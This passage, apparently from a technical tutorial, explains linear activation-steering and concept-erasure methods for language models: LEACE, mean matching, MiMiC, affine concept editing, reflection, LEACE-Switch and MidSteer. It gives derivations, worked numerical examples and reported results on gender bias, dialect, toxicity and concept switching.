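The vector g determines how large a multiple to subtract. Any g with g·s = 1 makes the averages equal, because the difference between them is then exactly the part that the map removes. The average squared change is ‖s‖² times the variance of g·x, so the best g is the one for which g·x varies least. That choice is

g = Σ⁻¹s / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

and substituting it gives the LEACE formula. Applying the argument to each coordinate separately shows that no other affine map does better.

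Whitening therefore affects how the property is measured, but the change is always along s. Suppose the group averages differ by s = (1, 1), and the activations have a variance of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation. Ordinary projection removes s by subtracting the mean of the two coordinates from both. Most of what it subtracts is unrelated variation from the first coordinate, and the average squared change is 50.5. LEACE measures the property almost entirely from the low-variance second coordinate, which reduces the average squared change to 1.98. For the four reviews, no direction varies much more than another, so LEACE lowers the change only from 6.45 to 6.44. It sends the negative review (1, 3) to (2.32, 4.75).

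Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the activations have zero mean, unit variance in every direction and no correlations. Projecting out a steering vector, a long-used rule of thumb, is then the best possible erasure. Real activations rarely meet these conditions, so projection usually does some avoidable damage.

The formula for LEACE in Singh and colleagues' paper has Σ^½ where it should have the pseudoinverse of Σ^½. The printed formula still makes the averages equal, but it weights the noisiest directions most heavily. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, the average squared change would be about 196.

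### From erasing to steering

After LEACE, both groups have the same average, which lies between their original averages. For the reviews, this average is (3.5, 4), which is neither positive nor negative. A neutral state is the wrong goal for someone who wants less toxic text.

The one-sided map that Singh and colleagues use instead still makes the averages equal. As a formula, it is

f(x) = Wx + b if x comes from the source group, and f(x) = x otherwise

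where W now stands for the matrix of the map, as it did before LEACE. The source group might be toxic text and the target group harmless text. Since the target activations stay fixed, the source average has to travel the whole distance.

That makes steering more expensive than erasing. Moving the average of the negative reviews from (2, 2) to (5, 6) takes a squared change of 25 for each negative review and none for the positive ones, or 12.5 on average, compared with 6.44 for LEACE. (A small multiple of the LEACE formula can also reverse a property instead of erasing it, which is a third task with its own theory.)

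The new function is one-sided, so it must also determine which group each activation belongs to before changing it. LEACE, by contrast, applies the same map to every activation. Gaintseva and colleagues note that an engineer can fold such a map into the model's weights, so that it adds no computation at run time.

*Oracle LEACE*, from the open research group EleutherAI, describes a subtler drawback of using labels for erasure. If the label of every activation is available, a map can shift each group straight to the overall average, which lowers the change for the reviews from 6.44 to 6.25. But this edit depends on the label, so it can add nonlinear information about the property while removing linear information. For example, if every entry in the activations were a whole number, shifting one group by 0.3 and the other by −0.2 would leave fractional parts that identify the group perfectly.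 EleutherAI therefore advises against training deep networks on activations edited in this way. The same reasoning applies to any steering that shifts only one group.

### Matching the averages

Let the source group have average μ and covariance Σ, and let the target group have average μ′ and covariance Σ′. A map that matches the averages must satisfy Wμ + b = μ′. The change it makes to a source activation is then

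f(x) − x = (μ′ − μ) + (W − I)(x − μ)

The first part is the same for every activation. The second part averages to zero, so the cross terms vanish when both sides are squared and averaged:

E‖f(x) − x‖² = ‖μ′ − μ‖² + tr[(W − I)Σ(W − I)ᵀ]

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is fixed by the condition. The second can't be negative, and it is zero when W is the identity matrix. The best map is therefore

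f(x) = x + μ′ − μ

This is mean matching, the plain steering vector at α = 1, which Singh and colleagues reach through a longer derivation. It is optimal only for this condition. The result does not justify using a strength of 3 or 0.5, and it assumes that a change is equally harmful in any direction.

The solution is unique only if the source activations vary in every direction. With fewer texts than dimensions they don't, and the fit doesn't determine how the matrix acts in the directions without variation. The choice doesn't affect the texts used for fitting, but it could greatly affect a new activation that does vary in those directions, so the safe option is to keep the identity matrix there.

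### Matching the covariances as well

Mean matching shifts every source activation by the same vector. If toxic activations are more spread out than harmless ones, they stay more spread out afterward, and a nonlinear classifier can still tell the two groups apart. Singh and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the steered source activations have the same covariance as the target activations. They call the resulting map MiMiC, for minimally modified counterfactuals.

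The steered covariance is WΣWᵀ, so the new condition is WΣWᵀ = Σ′. Substituting it into the expression for the average squared change gives

E‖f(x) − x‖² = ‖μ′ − μ‖² + tr Σ + tr Σ′ − 2 tr(WΣ)

Everything except the last term is fixed, so the best W is the one that makes tr(WΣ) as large as possible. To find it, define M = Σ^½WΣ^½, which has the same trace as WΣ. The condition then becomes

MMᵀ = Σ^½Σ′Σ^½

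Every solution has the form M = (Σ^½Σ′Σ^½)^½U, where U is a rotation or reflection. Since U can only reduce the trace, the best choice is U = I. Solving for W gives

W = Σ^−½(Σ^½Σ′Σ^½)^½Σ^−½

b = μ′ − Wμ

If the two covariances are equal, this W reduces to the identity matrix and MiMiC becomes mean matching.

The two conditions do not determine the map by themselves, because every choice of U satisfies them. Singh and colleagues mistakenly say otherwise at the end of their proof. One choice of U might mirror the activations along some unrelated direction, which would give the right average and covariance but reverse part of the content. The least-change criterion rules out such maps.

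The formula predates language models and appears in optimal transport, which studies how to rearrange one distribution into another with the least total movement, like moving a pile of sand into a new shape. When movement is measured by squared distance and both distributions are Gaussian, this map is the optimal rearrangement. A Gaussian is determined by its average and covariance, so matching those two matches the whole distribution.

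Real activations aren't Gaussian, so the steered activations will share the target's average and covariance but may differ from it in other ways, for instance by forming separate clusters. Applying this matrix is still the smallest change that achieves those two statistics, even when nonlinear maps are allowed. Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*, prove that no pair of random vectors with the given covariances, whatever their distributions and however they are paired, can be closer on average than an activation and its image under the matrix.

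*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) and *One Vector or Many?* (2026) both describe the plain steering vector as the optimal transport map between two Gaussians with equal covariances. Adding a difference of means therefore implicitly assumes that the two groups have the same shape. Newer methods drop this assumption by splitting each group into clusters or, as in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026), by letting the direction of the change depend on the activation.

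### How content gets in

A small example shows what the second condition can cost. Suppose activations have two entries, the first recording the property and the second recording some content that ought to stay the same. The groups are:

- source: average (−1, 0), with variances of 1 for the property and 4 for the content
- target: average (1, 0.5), with variances of 4 for the property and 1 for the content

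The property and content entries are uncorrelated. Mean matching adds (2, 0.5) to every source activation. For MiMiC, Σ^½Σ′Σ^½ is diagonal with both entries equal to 4, and the formula gives a diagonal matrix W with entries 2 and ½. MiMiC therefore doubles the property entry and halves the content entry, then adds an offset of (3, 0.5).

| Source activation | After mean matching | After MiMiC |
|---|---|---|
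| (−1, 2) | (1, 2.5) | (1, 1.5) |
| (−1, −2) | (1, −1.5) | (1, −0.5) |
| (0, 0) | (2, 0.5) | (3, 0.5) |
| (−2, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) |

The first two activations have the same property value and differ by 4 in content. Mean matching preserves that difference, while MiMiC cuts it to 2. MiMiC halves every difference along the content axis because the target texts happen to vary half as much as the source texts along that axis.

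In terms of texts, the source might be complaints about every aspect of a restaurant and the target compliments mostly about the food. Steering should turn a complaint about the waiter into a compliment about the waiter. But a map that matches the target distribution also makes the text more likely to be about food, because the compliments differ from the complaints in topic as well as sentiment. Even mean matching moves the content by 0.5 here, since the means also differ along the content axis.

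MiMiC can also shift content when the correlation between property and content differs between the two groups. Suppose both groups have a variance of 1 on each axis, but property and content have a correlation of 0.6 in the target and none in the source. MiMiC has to create that correlation, so a source activation with average content that is one unit above its group's average on the property moves about 0.32 units further along the content axis.

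Neither formula distinguishes the property from other differences between the two groups. Relatedly, Gaintseva and colleagues describe MiMiC as suited to tasks where the averages and covariances of the groups fully characterise the desired change. Pairing each source text with a target text that covers the same content can help, because the content will then have the same average and variance in both groups. In the example, MiMiC would then leave the second axis unchanged.

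### Estimating a covariance

MiMiC also needs far more data than mean matching. For activations with 768 entries, the mean has 768 entries, but the covariance has 295,296 distinct ones. With too few texts, the estimated covariance has no variation in some directions, so it can't be inverted. *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural Language Models* (Singh, 2025), the master's thesis that grew out of the 2024 paper, deals with this by adding a small number to each diagonal entry.

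*From Suppression to Repair* (2026) applies the same Gaussian map to a model that describes images, in order to stop it from mentioning objects that aren't there. It restricts the map to a subspace with k dimensions and blends each estimated covariance with a featureless one:

Σ ← (1 − ρ)Σ + ρ(tr Σ / k)I + εI

The number ρ lies between 0 and 1, and the small ε ensures that an inverse exists. Statisticians call this shrinkage and use it to reduce noise, but it also weakens the covariance condition. At ρ = 1, each covariance has equal variance in all directions, so W can only scale everything by a single factor. In the two-axis example that factor is 1, so MiMiC becomes mean matching. At ρ = 0.5 (ignoring ε), MiMiC reduces differences in content by about 27 percent, compared with 50 percent at ρ = 0. An engineer worried about imported content could therefore use ρ to choose a point between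 the two methods, although that isn't its usual purpose.

### Bias by neighbours

Research on gender bias gives one reason to match covariances. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg showed that methods for removing gender from word vectors can hide the bias without removing it. Words with the same gender association may still lie close together after the linear signal is gone, which is known as bias by neighbours.

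Singh and colleagues measure it as the gap between two average squared distances, one between pairs of activations from the same group and one between pairs from different groups. They prove that MiMiC reduces this gap to zero. The proof rests on a standard fact about independent random vectors x and y:

E‖x − y‖² = ‖μx − μy‖² + tr Σx + tr Σy

After MiMiC, the two groups have the same average and the same covariance, so pairs within a group and pairs across groups are equally far apart on average.

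The guarantee is limited because the formula depends on the covariances only through their traces. In the two-axis example, both traces are 5, so mean matching alone brings the gap to zero. But the source activations still vary most along the content axis and the target activations along the property axis, and a nonlinear classifier could exploit that difference. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an average over all pairs doesn't determine what happens among an activation's nearest neighbours, which they tested separately.

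### Biographies and tweets

Their first experiments, published in 2024, used short biographies from the web and generated no text. Each biography was labelled with a gender and one of 28 professions. They recorded one activation vector per biography from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, and a small neural network predicted each person's gender from the vector with 96.8 percent accuracy. They then moved the vectors that the network classed as male towards the female ones, and trained a linear classifier to predict the profession.

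Singh and colleagues measured bias by the true-positive gap. For surgeons, for example, this is the difference between the share of female surgeons and the share of male surgeons that the classifier correctly identifies. They combined the gaps for all professions by taking their root mean square. Each cell in the table gives the combined gap (lower is better), then the classifier's accuracy on professions.

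| Model | No change | LEACE | Mean matching | MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 / 0.799 | 0.137 / 0.797 | 0.141 / 0.797 | 0.093 / 0.785 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 / 0.676 | 0.093 / 0.670 | 0.094 / 0.670 | 0.070 / 0.660 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 / 0.786 | 0.133 / 0.795 | 0.139 / 0.797 | 0.085 / 0.783 |

LEACE and mean matching performed almost identically, as expected, since both impose the same condition. MiMiC reduced the gap much further for BERT and Llama 2 but lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

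Equal averages probably left so much bias for a linear classifier to pick up because guardedness makes the averages of all men and all women equal, while the true-positive gap compares men and women within the same profession. Female and male surgeons can still have different averages even if women and men overall do not. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes global guardedness from a stricter condition that has to hold within each class of the task. MiMiC doesn't impose the stricter condition either, so its success here is an empirical finding that doesn't follow from the theory.

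MiMiC also left less clustering by gender than mean matching did. After MiMiC, about 52 percent of the 128 biographies closest to a given one shared its gender, roughly what chance would give.

A second experiment used tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with sentiment labels derived from emojis. Singh and colleagues varied how strongly dialect and sentiment went together, from no relation to a dataset in which the African-American English tweets were 95 percent positive. They steered the activations of the Standard American English tweets towards those of the other dialect and trained a sentiment classifier on the result. These figures come from the full table of results. (The main text gives different accuracies.)

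| Share of African-American English tweets that are positive | Gap before | Gap after mean matching | Gap after MiMiC | Accuracy before | Accuracy after mean matching | Accuracy after MiMiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.838 |
| 75% | 0.108 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.878 | 0.756 | 0.751 |
| 95% | 0.193 | 0.069 | 0.086 | 0.907 | 0.647 | 0.647 |

Singh and colleagues emphasise that the gap no longer grows with the bias in the data, which is broadly right, although it rises at the highest levels of bias. They call the effect on accuracy moderate, but accuracy fell by 26 points in the most biased dataset.

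Some of that fall was desirable. When dialect almost perfectly predicts sentiment, a classifier can score well by relying on dialect, so removing dialect should lower its score. But on balanced data, the classifier reached 0.845 from sentiment alone, so a result of 0.647 suggests that the steering removed sentiment as well. This is the same problem as in the restaurant example. When one dialect's tweets are nearly all positive and the other's nearly all negative, the difference between their averages is largely a difference in sentiment, and no formula that uses only those two groups can separate dialect from sentiment.

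### Making GPT-2 less toxic

The third experiment steered a model while it generated text. Singh and colleagues fitted both maps to GPT-2 Large's last-layer activations at the final token of online comments, which people had labelled as toxic or not. They gave the model 10,000 harmless prompts and drew 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. Perspective, an automatic service for rating comments, scored the toxicity of each continuation.

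At each step of generation, Singh and colleagues steered the current activation only if it was closer to the toxic average than to the harmless one. They found that this rule worked better than a trained classifier. But it can fail because distance depends on content as well as on the property. In the two-axis example, the activation (−0.5, 3) is on the source side of the property axis but lies closer to the target average, so the rule would not steer it.

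The expected maximum toxicity in the table is the score of the most toxic of each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. A larger GPT-2 computed the perplexity of the generated text. The last column gives the steered model's own perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia articles. It shows how much steering disturbs the model's predictions on text that needed no correction.

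| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Share of toxic continuations | Perplexity of generated text | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | 22.6 |
| Mean matching, selected activations | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.00 | 22.72 |
| MiMiC, selected activations | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
| Mean matching, all activations | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.65 |
| MiMiC, all activations | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.44 | 54.0 |

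Both maps reduced toxicity. MiMiC reduced it more, by about a quarter, but also raised perplexity more. For each 0.01 reduction in expected maximum toxicity, perplexity rose by about 0.56 with mean matching and 0.60 with MiMiC. On these numbers, MiMiC seems to steer more strongly, but it doesn't clearly raise perplexity less for the same reduction in toxicity. Comparing it with mean matching at a higher strength would have shown whether the covariance condition helps, but Singh and colleagues report mean matching only at full strength.

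In the last row, MiMiC was applied to every activation. It produced the least toxic text of any method in the comparison, but it more than doubled the model's perplexity on encyclopedia articles. The selection rule matters because the formula is only meant for source activations. In the two-axis example, the formula would move an activation at the target average, (1, 0.5), which needs no change, to (5, 0.75), far beyond the target group.

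Several older methods did better than selective steering with either map. DExperts, which combines the model with one copy trained on harmless text and another trained on toxic text, reached an expected maximum toxicity of 0.21 with a perplexity of 27.15, beating MiMiC on both measures. PPLM, the gradient method from 2019, reduced toxicity only slightly, to 0.38. Singh and colleagues suggest that their maps may do worse because they fitted them on the final token of complete comments but applied them at every token, where activations may be distributed differently. They also point to the limits of linear maps, though whether nonlinear maps do better is a separate question. They note that their approach has the advantage of needing neither further training of the model nor gradients during generation.

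The aim was to change the toxicity of the text and keep the rest. In his thesis, Singh compares this to image style transfer, which renders the content of one picture in the style of another. But the experiment measured only toxicity, perplexity (a weak measure even of fluency) and the variety of words and phrases. It did not compare the meaning of steered and unsteered text.

The published examples show how much such a score might have mattered. One prompt has the football player Richard Sherman running over to his former coach. He screams an insult in the unsteered continuation but thanks the coach for his teaching in the steered one, so the scene stays the same and only the tone changes. Another prompt mentions audio recordings of two Liberal operatives. The unsteered continuation attributes the recordings to the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation and has one operative insult Donald Trump,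 whereas the steered one moves the story to Australia and makes it about misconduct in a different party. A third steered continuation ends by repeating the word "science". Since the program drew tokens at random, two unsteered continuations might also have been set in different countries, and a handful of examples can't show how often steering caused such changes.

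## Replacing one property with another and leaving the rest alone

Mean matching and MiMiC move one group of activations to where another group lies, so they need a separate rule to decide which activations to move. Concept switching needs no such rule because it applies one affine map to every activation. Suppose an engineer wants a model to write about cats wherever it would have written about dogs. The map should change activations that represent dogs into ones that represent cats. It should leave activations for cats and all other concepts unchanged, whether they are related to dogs, like wolves and horses, or unrelated, like tax law.

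Adding a steering vector that points from dogs to cats can replace dogs with cats, but it doesn't leave the rest alone, because it shifts every activation towards cats by the same amount, even when the text is about tax law. The size of the change has to depend on how strongly the activation represents dogs, so the map needs a matrix.

### Reflection works in both directions

Ishibashi, Sudoh and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer*, set a similar task for word vectors. They wanted one function that turns "man" into "woman" and "woman" into "man" but leaves "person" unchanged, without anyone labelling the words first. Applying such a function twice must return every word to where it started, as reflection across a plane does. Reflection moves a word on one side of the plane to the same distance on the other side, and leaves a word on the plane where it is.

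In practice, a single mirror rarely produced the right word. With word2vec vectors, it converted 36 percent of capitals and countries into their partners, 21 percent of gendered words, and no singular or plural nouns. It left at least 99.8 percent of 1,000 unrelated words unchanged, but a word counts as unchanged if its new vector is still closest to its old one, so a map that hardly moves anything also scores close to 100 percent. Accuracy rose when a neural network chose a different mirror for each word, but the resulting map was no longer affine.

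Ishibashi and colleagues wanted the exchange to go both ways. This is a fault when the goal is only to replace dogs with cats, because the same formula also turns cats into dogs. In the earlier review example, the reflection that moves the negative review (1, 3) to the positive side also moves the positive review (4, 6) to (1.72, 2.96), among the negative reviews.

Reflection is nevertheless a common way to switch concepts. *CASteer* (2025) uses it to make image generators draw one thing when the prompt asks for another. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024) builds on the fact that reflecting an activation across a hyperplane through the origin preserves its length.

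In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) used a one-way version, flipping the sign of an activation's component along a direction only if the activation lay on the wrong side of the mirror. They did this to test whether the language model BERT relies on clause boundaries when it chooses between "is" and "are". But they also multiplied the component by four, so activations already on the right side moved further out. The map isn't affine, because it treats the two sides differently.

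### Setting a property to a chosen level

In the review example, the overall average served as the zero point for both reflection and projection. In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) instead use the average activation of texts without the property. One of their reasons for rejecting the origin as the zero point is that most behaviours are typically present in a model to some degree.

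Let r⁺ and r⁻ be the average activations with and without the property, and let r = r⁺ − r⁻. Relative to a reference point v₀, the amount of the property in an activation h is

r·(h − v₀) / ‖r‖²

To set this amount to a chosen value α, the map removes the part of h that lies along r, puts back the reference point's part, and adds α times r. Marshall and colleagues require the steered activations to average r⁻ at α = 0 and r⁺ at α = 1. This fixes the length of r and makes r⁻ the natural reference point. The result is affine concept editing:

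f(h) = h − proj(h) + proj(r⁻) + αr

where proj(h) is the part of h along r. For the reviews, r⁻ is (2, 2) and r⁺ is (5, 6). At α = 1, the negative review (1, 3) goes to (3.88, 6.84) and the positive review (4, 6) to (4.36, 6.48). Both then have a sentiment score of 7.8, the positive average. Under plain addition, α is the size of a push, and the final level depends on where the activation started. Here α is the final level itself.

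In tests on ten open models, affine concept editing controlled refusals more consistently than plain addition did. On one of these models, it produced coherent text where projection through the origin had produced nonsense.

When used to switch concepts, it meets the first aim, because negative reviews become positive. It also meets the second on average, because the average positive review stays where it is. But it sets every other activation to the same level too, so an activation from a text about tax law would also end up with a sentiment score of 7.8.

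### Reversing the cross-covariance

Gaintseva and colleagues pose switching as a least-change problem. LEACE erases a property by making the cross-covariance of activations and labels zero. Their first method, LEACE-Switch, keeps its size and reverses its sign:

Cov(f(x), z) = −Cov(x, z)

For a yes-or-no property, this means that the difference between the two group averages has to change from s, the steering vector, to −s.

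The solution follows from LEACE. To erase the property, the map has to subtract s from the difference between the averages. To reverse it, the map has to subtract 2s. The cheapest way to do this is to make exactly twice the change that LEACE makes to each activation:

A = I − 2W⁺(WΣxz)(WΣxz)⁺W

where W is again the whitening matrix, and the offset again keeps the overall average in place. Doubling every change quadruples the average squared change, from 6.44 to 25.8 for the four reviews. LEACE-Switch sends (1, 3) to (3.63, 6.51), close to where reflection sends it.

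If the activations have zero mean, unit variance in every direction and no correlations, this formula becomes ordinary reflection through the origin. Otherwise, reflection still reverses the difference between the averages, but without an offset it can move all the activations to a region where they seldom lie. The condition doesn't prevent this, because adding a constant to every activation leaves a covariance unchanged. Without whitening, reflection also disturbs more unrelated variation than necessary. In the earlier example with variances of 100 and 1, the average squared change is 202 for a centred reflection and about 7.9 for LEACE-Switch.

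Marshall and colleagues tried replacing the projection in their method with LEACE, which uses whitening. In preliminary experiments, this did not improve control and in many cases made it worse.

LEACE-Switch assumes that every example in the dataset belongs to exactly one of the two concepts. This can be true of positive and negative reviews, but not of dogs and cats, because most text is about neither. The method also assumes that the user wants a complete swap, with cats becoming dogs as thoroughly as dogs become cats.

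### MidSteer

The second method, MidSteer, drops both assumptions. Let z₁ be 1 for texts about dogs and z₂ be 1 for texts about cats, with many texts about neither. The new condition is

Cov(f(x), z₁) = Cov(x, z₂)

After steering, the activations must have the same cross-covariance with the dog label as the original activations had with the cat label. The cross-covariance with a label is p(μ − m), where p is the share of texts with the label, μ is their average activation and m is the overall average. If dogs and cats are equally common, the average dog activation moves to the average cat activation. If cats are half as common as dogs, it ends up only halfway between the overall average and the average cat activation. The cat and dog samples should therefore be weighted equally.

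To find the map, write Σxz₁ and Σxz₂ for the two cross-covariances. The map has to turn the first into the second, which it can do by adding a multiple of their difference:

f(x) = x + (g·(x − m))(Σxz₂ − Σxz₁), with g·Σxz₁ = 1

The number g·(x − m) measures how much "dog" the activation contains. As with LEACE, the smallest change comes from the g for which this measurement varies least over the whole dataset. Gaintseva and colleagues reach the same answer with Lagrange multipliers and write its matrix as

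A = I + W⁺(ΣWX,Z₂ − ΣWX,Z₁)ΣWX,Z₁⁺W

ΣWX,Z₁ and ΣWX,Z₂ are the cross-covariances after whitening. Calling them a and b shortens the formula to A = I + W⁺(b − a)a⁺W.

Both earlier formulas are special cases of this one. If b is zero, there is nothing to replace dogs with, and MidSteer becomes LEACE. If every text is about either dogs or cats, then b = −a, and MidSteer becomes LEACE-Switch. The formula can also handle several replacements at once if the source concepts have independent directions. It fails if a is zero, because the activations then contain no linear trace of dogs.

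### Which concepts the map leaves alone

Suppose the activations are already whitened and have two entries, with a = (0.2, 0) for dogs and b = (0, 0.2) for cats. Then b − a is (−0.2, 0.2), the pseudoinverse a⁺ is the row (5, 0), and

A = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

This matrix adds the first entry to the second and then sets the first to zero. It sends a to b and leaves b unchanged. The reflection that sends a to b swaps the two entries, so it also sends b to a.

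A third entry can stand for everything unrelated to dogs and cats. In the table, the dog entry for wolves is half the dog entry for dogs.

| Concept | Before | After MidSteer | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (0.2, 0, 0) | (0, 0.2, 0) | (0, 0.2, 0) |
| Cats | (0, 0.2, 0) | (0, 0.2, 0) | (0.2, 0, 0) |
| Wolves | (0.1, 0, 0.2) | (0, 0.1, 0.2) | (0, 0.1, 0.2) |
| Tax law | (0, 0, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0.2) | (0, 0, 0.2) |

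Wolves lose their dog component and gain an equal amount of cat. In general, MidSteer changes a concept with whitened direction c by

(a·c / ‖a‖²)(b − a)

If a and b differ, this is zero only when c is orthogonal to a. So any concept that overlaps with dogs in the whitened space moves towards cats in proportion to the overlap.

The same rule applies to text about cats, which was unchanged in the example because a and b are orthogonal. The method does not ensure this. If b were (0.1, 0.2), the map would send it to (0.05, 0.3), making text about cats more catlike. MidSteer's condition covers only text about dogs. The effect on everything else depends on the geometry of the activations and the general preference for small changes. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) instead gives each concept on a list its own coordinate, so that changing one leaves the others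 on the list unaltered.

Raising the steering strength makes the spillover worse. Gaintseva and colleagues set the strength by multiplying the added part of the matrix by a number β. At β = 5, the wolves in the table would move to (−0.4, 0.5, 0.2), where the cat component is larger than the wolf component.

### Dogs into cats

Gaintseva and colleagues tested three replacements: horses with motorcycles, dogs with cats, and chihuahuas with muffins. They steered the output of every self-attention layer in Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B. To fit the maps, they used 1,000 texts for the concepts and 50,000 general texts for the overall covariance, although results on Llama 2 barely changed beyond 5,000. The covariance needs computing only once per model, which took under half an hour for Qwen2.5 14B. Each new concept then takes about a minute.

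For each concept, they filled in 80 templates, such as "Write a short story about a ...", and generated ten texts from each with different random seeds. They did the same for four other concepts, chosen to range from similar to distant. For dogs and cats, these were wolves, cows, pigs and legislators. A judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, rated each text's relevance to a given concept from 0 to 10. The table shows how a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated Llama 2's texts. A full switch corresponds to β = 2 for reflection and LEACE-Switch, and β = 1 for MidSteer.

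| Method | Dog prompts: dog / cat | Cat prompts: dog / cat | Wolf prompts: wolf / cat | Cow prompts: cow / cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.7 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 9.7 | 9.5 / 0.0 | 9.8 / 0.0 |
| Reflection, β = 2 | 6.8 / 3.8 | 8.3 / 1.9 | 9.5 / 0.1 | 9.7 / 0.0 |
| LEACE-Switch, β = 2 | 6.5 / 3.6 | 6.8 / 3.4 | 9.5 / 0.1 | 9.8 / 0.0 |
| MidSteer, β = 1 | 9.5 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 9.7 | 9.5 / 0.0 | 9.8 / 0.0 |
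| MidSteer, β = 3 | 0.7 / 9.2 | 0.1 / 9.7 | 9.2 / 0.4 | 9.7 / 0.1 |
| MidSteer, β = 5 | 0.1 / 9.7 | 0.1 / 9.8 | 6.3 / 3.9 | 8.3 / 2.0 |

As the theory predicts, Reflection and LEACE-Switch turned dogs into cats and also cats into dogs. They were better at the second change, which was unwanted. MidSteer at β = 3 replaced nearly all the dogs with cats, left the cats alone and hardly affected the wolves.

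However, MidSteer did almost nothing at β = 1, the strength at which the theorem applies. The model kept writing about dogs, even though the average dog activation should equal the average cat activation at this strength. Other methods have also needed more than their nominal full strength. *CASteer* sometimes needed more than the full reflection, and affine concept editing worked best a little beyond α = 1.

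One possible explanation is that Gaintseva and colleagues change only what the attention layers add, while the residual stream still carries the word "dog" from the prompt. Marshall and colleagues edit the residual stream so that no information can flow around the edit. MidSteer did work at β = 1 on the image generator SDXL, which fits this explanation because the steered layers there are the main route from the prompt to the picture. Horse prompts produced motorcycles, and motorcycle prompts still did.

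At β = 5, cats appeared in the texts about wolves, cows and pigs. The two judges ranked the three methods in the same order but disagreed about how severe the problem was. GPT-4o-mini still rated the texts from cow prompts 8.3 for cows, while Llama 3.1 rated them only 4.6. Replacing chihuahuas with muffins using MidSteer also affected texts about dogs, whose dog rating fell from 9.7 to 3.7 at β = 5. Chihuahuas are dogs, so the directions for the two concepts are very unlikely to be orthogonal.

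MidSteer's advantage was less clear on the smaller Qwen. Reflection at β = 2 lowered the dog rating on dog prompts to 3.2, while texts about cats stayed mostly about cats, with a cat rating of 7.8. With MidSteer at β = 5, the dog rating was 4.3 and the cat rating 8.5. Both methods did about the same damage to texts about wolves.

These ratings measure whether a text is still about cows, which is a weaker test than whether its content is the same. When asked for a story about a motorcycle, the larger Qwen wrote about an old Kawasaki called Thunder in San Francisco. With reflection, it wrote about a stallion named Max. With MidSteer, it wrote about a motorcycle, but one called Racer that belonged to a man named Jake. This would count as perfect preservation under the concept rating. But a second unsteered story might have differed just as much from the first.

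### Toxicity into helpfulness

The same three methods were also used to replace toxicity with helpfulness. Chat models often refuse when a template asks for something toxic, so Gaintseva and colleagues used prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, and kept only the more toxic ones. Automatic classifiers scored toxicity and helpfulness. The unrelated concepts were sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics. The last column is the BERTScore between steered and unsteered answers to MMLU exam questions. These are the results for Llama 2 at β = 5:

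| Method | Toxicity | Helpfulness | Unrelated concepts | Similarity to unsteered answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.371 | 0.117 | 8.46 | 1.00 |
| Reflection | 0.380 | 0.029 | 3.11 | 0.90 |
| LEACE-Switch | 0.346 | 0.116 | 8.47 | 0.95 |
| MidSteer | 0.281 | 0.117 | 8.48 | 0.94 |

MidSteer reduced toxicity by about a quarter and left the ratings for unrelated concepts unchanged. Helpfulness did not rise, so the experiment does not show that helpfulness replaced toxicity. LEACE-Switch kept the answers slightly closer to the unsteered ones but removed much less toxicity.

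Reflection is a weak baseline here. Its formula has no offset, so it measures toxicity from the origin, and at β = 5 it multiplies each activation's component along the steering vector by −4. A reflection centred on the overall average would have shown how much of the damage came from measuring from the origin and how much from the lack of whitening.

The same β also gives the two methods different strengths. At β = 5, MidSteer runs at five times its full switch and LEACE-Switch at two and a half times. It is fairer to compare settings that change the answers by the same amount. MidSteer at β = 2 and LEACE-Switch at β = 4 both have a similarity of 0.959, with nearly equal toxicity scores of 0.343 and 0.339. MidSteer does better only at higher strengths. Its toxicity is 0.309 at β = 3, with a similarity of 0.949, while LEACE-Switch at β = 5 is still at 0.346, with a similarity of 0.954. MidSteer's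 toxicity then rises to 0.330 at β = 4 before falling to 0.281, so gaps of a few hundredths may be noise.

On the larger Qwen, MidSteer at β = 5 lowered toxicity only from 0.265 to 0.256, while LEACE-Switch lowered it to 0.244 and stayed closer to the unsteered answers. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and both are far behind current models, so it is unclear whether MidSteer's better result on Llama 2 would hold for newer models.

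*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) provides newer evidence on swapping concepts, but for single answers instead of whole texts. The researchers used pairs of fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same relation but different concepts. They removed one sentence's concept from the activations, added the other's, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. Across 2,400 trials, covering both directions of each pair, the other sentence's answer entered the model's ten most probable answers 27.6 to 60.9 percent of the time. In 15.7 to 59.4 percent of trials, that answer entered the top ten and the original answer dropped out.

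## Protecting named information while a property is removed

LEACE and MidSteer change the activations as little as their conditions allow, but even this minimal change can damage content correlated with the property. If most of the polite emails in a collection are about business, erasing politeness also erases part of the information that identifies business emails. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes a case in which LEACE kept only 0.07 of the covariance between the activations and the label to be preserved.

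An engineer who knows which information must be kept can constrain the map to preserve it. Holstege and colleagues' method, SPLICE, protects a labelled piece of content. AlphaSteer, a method for making chat models refuse harmful requests, protects the activations of a chosen set of prompts.

### Kernel and range

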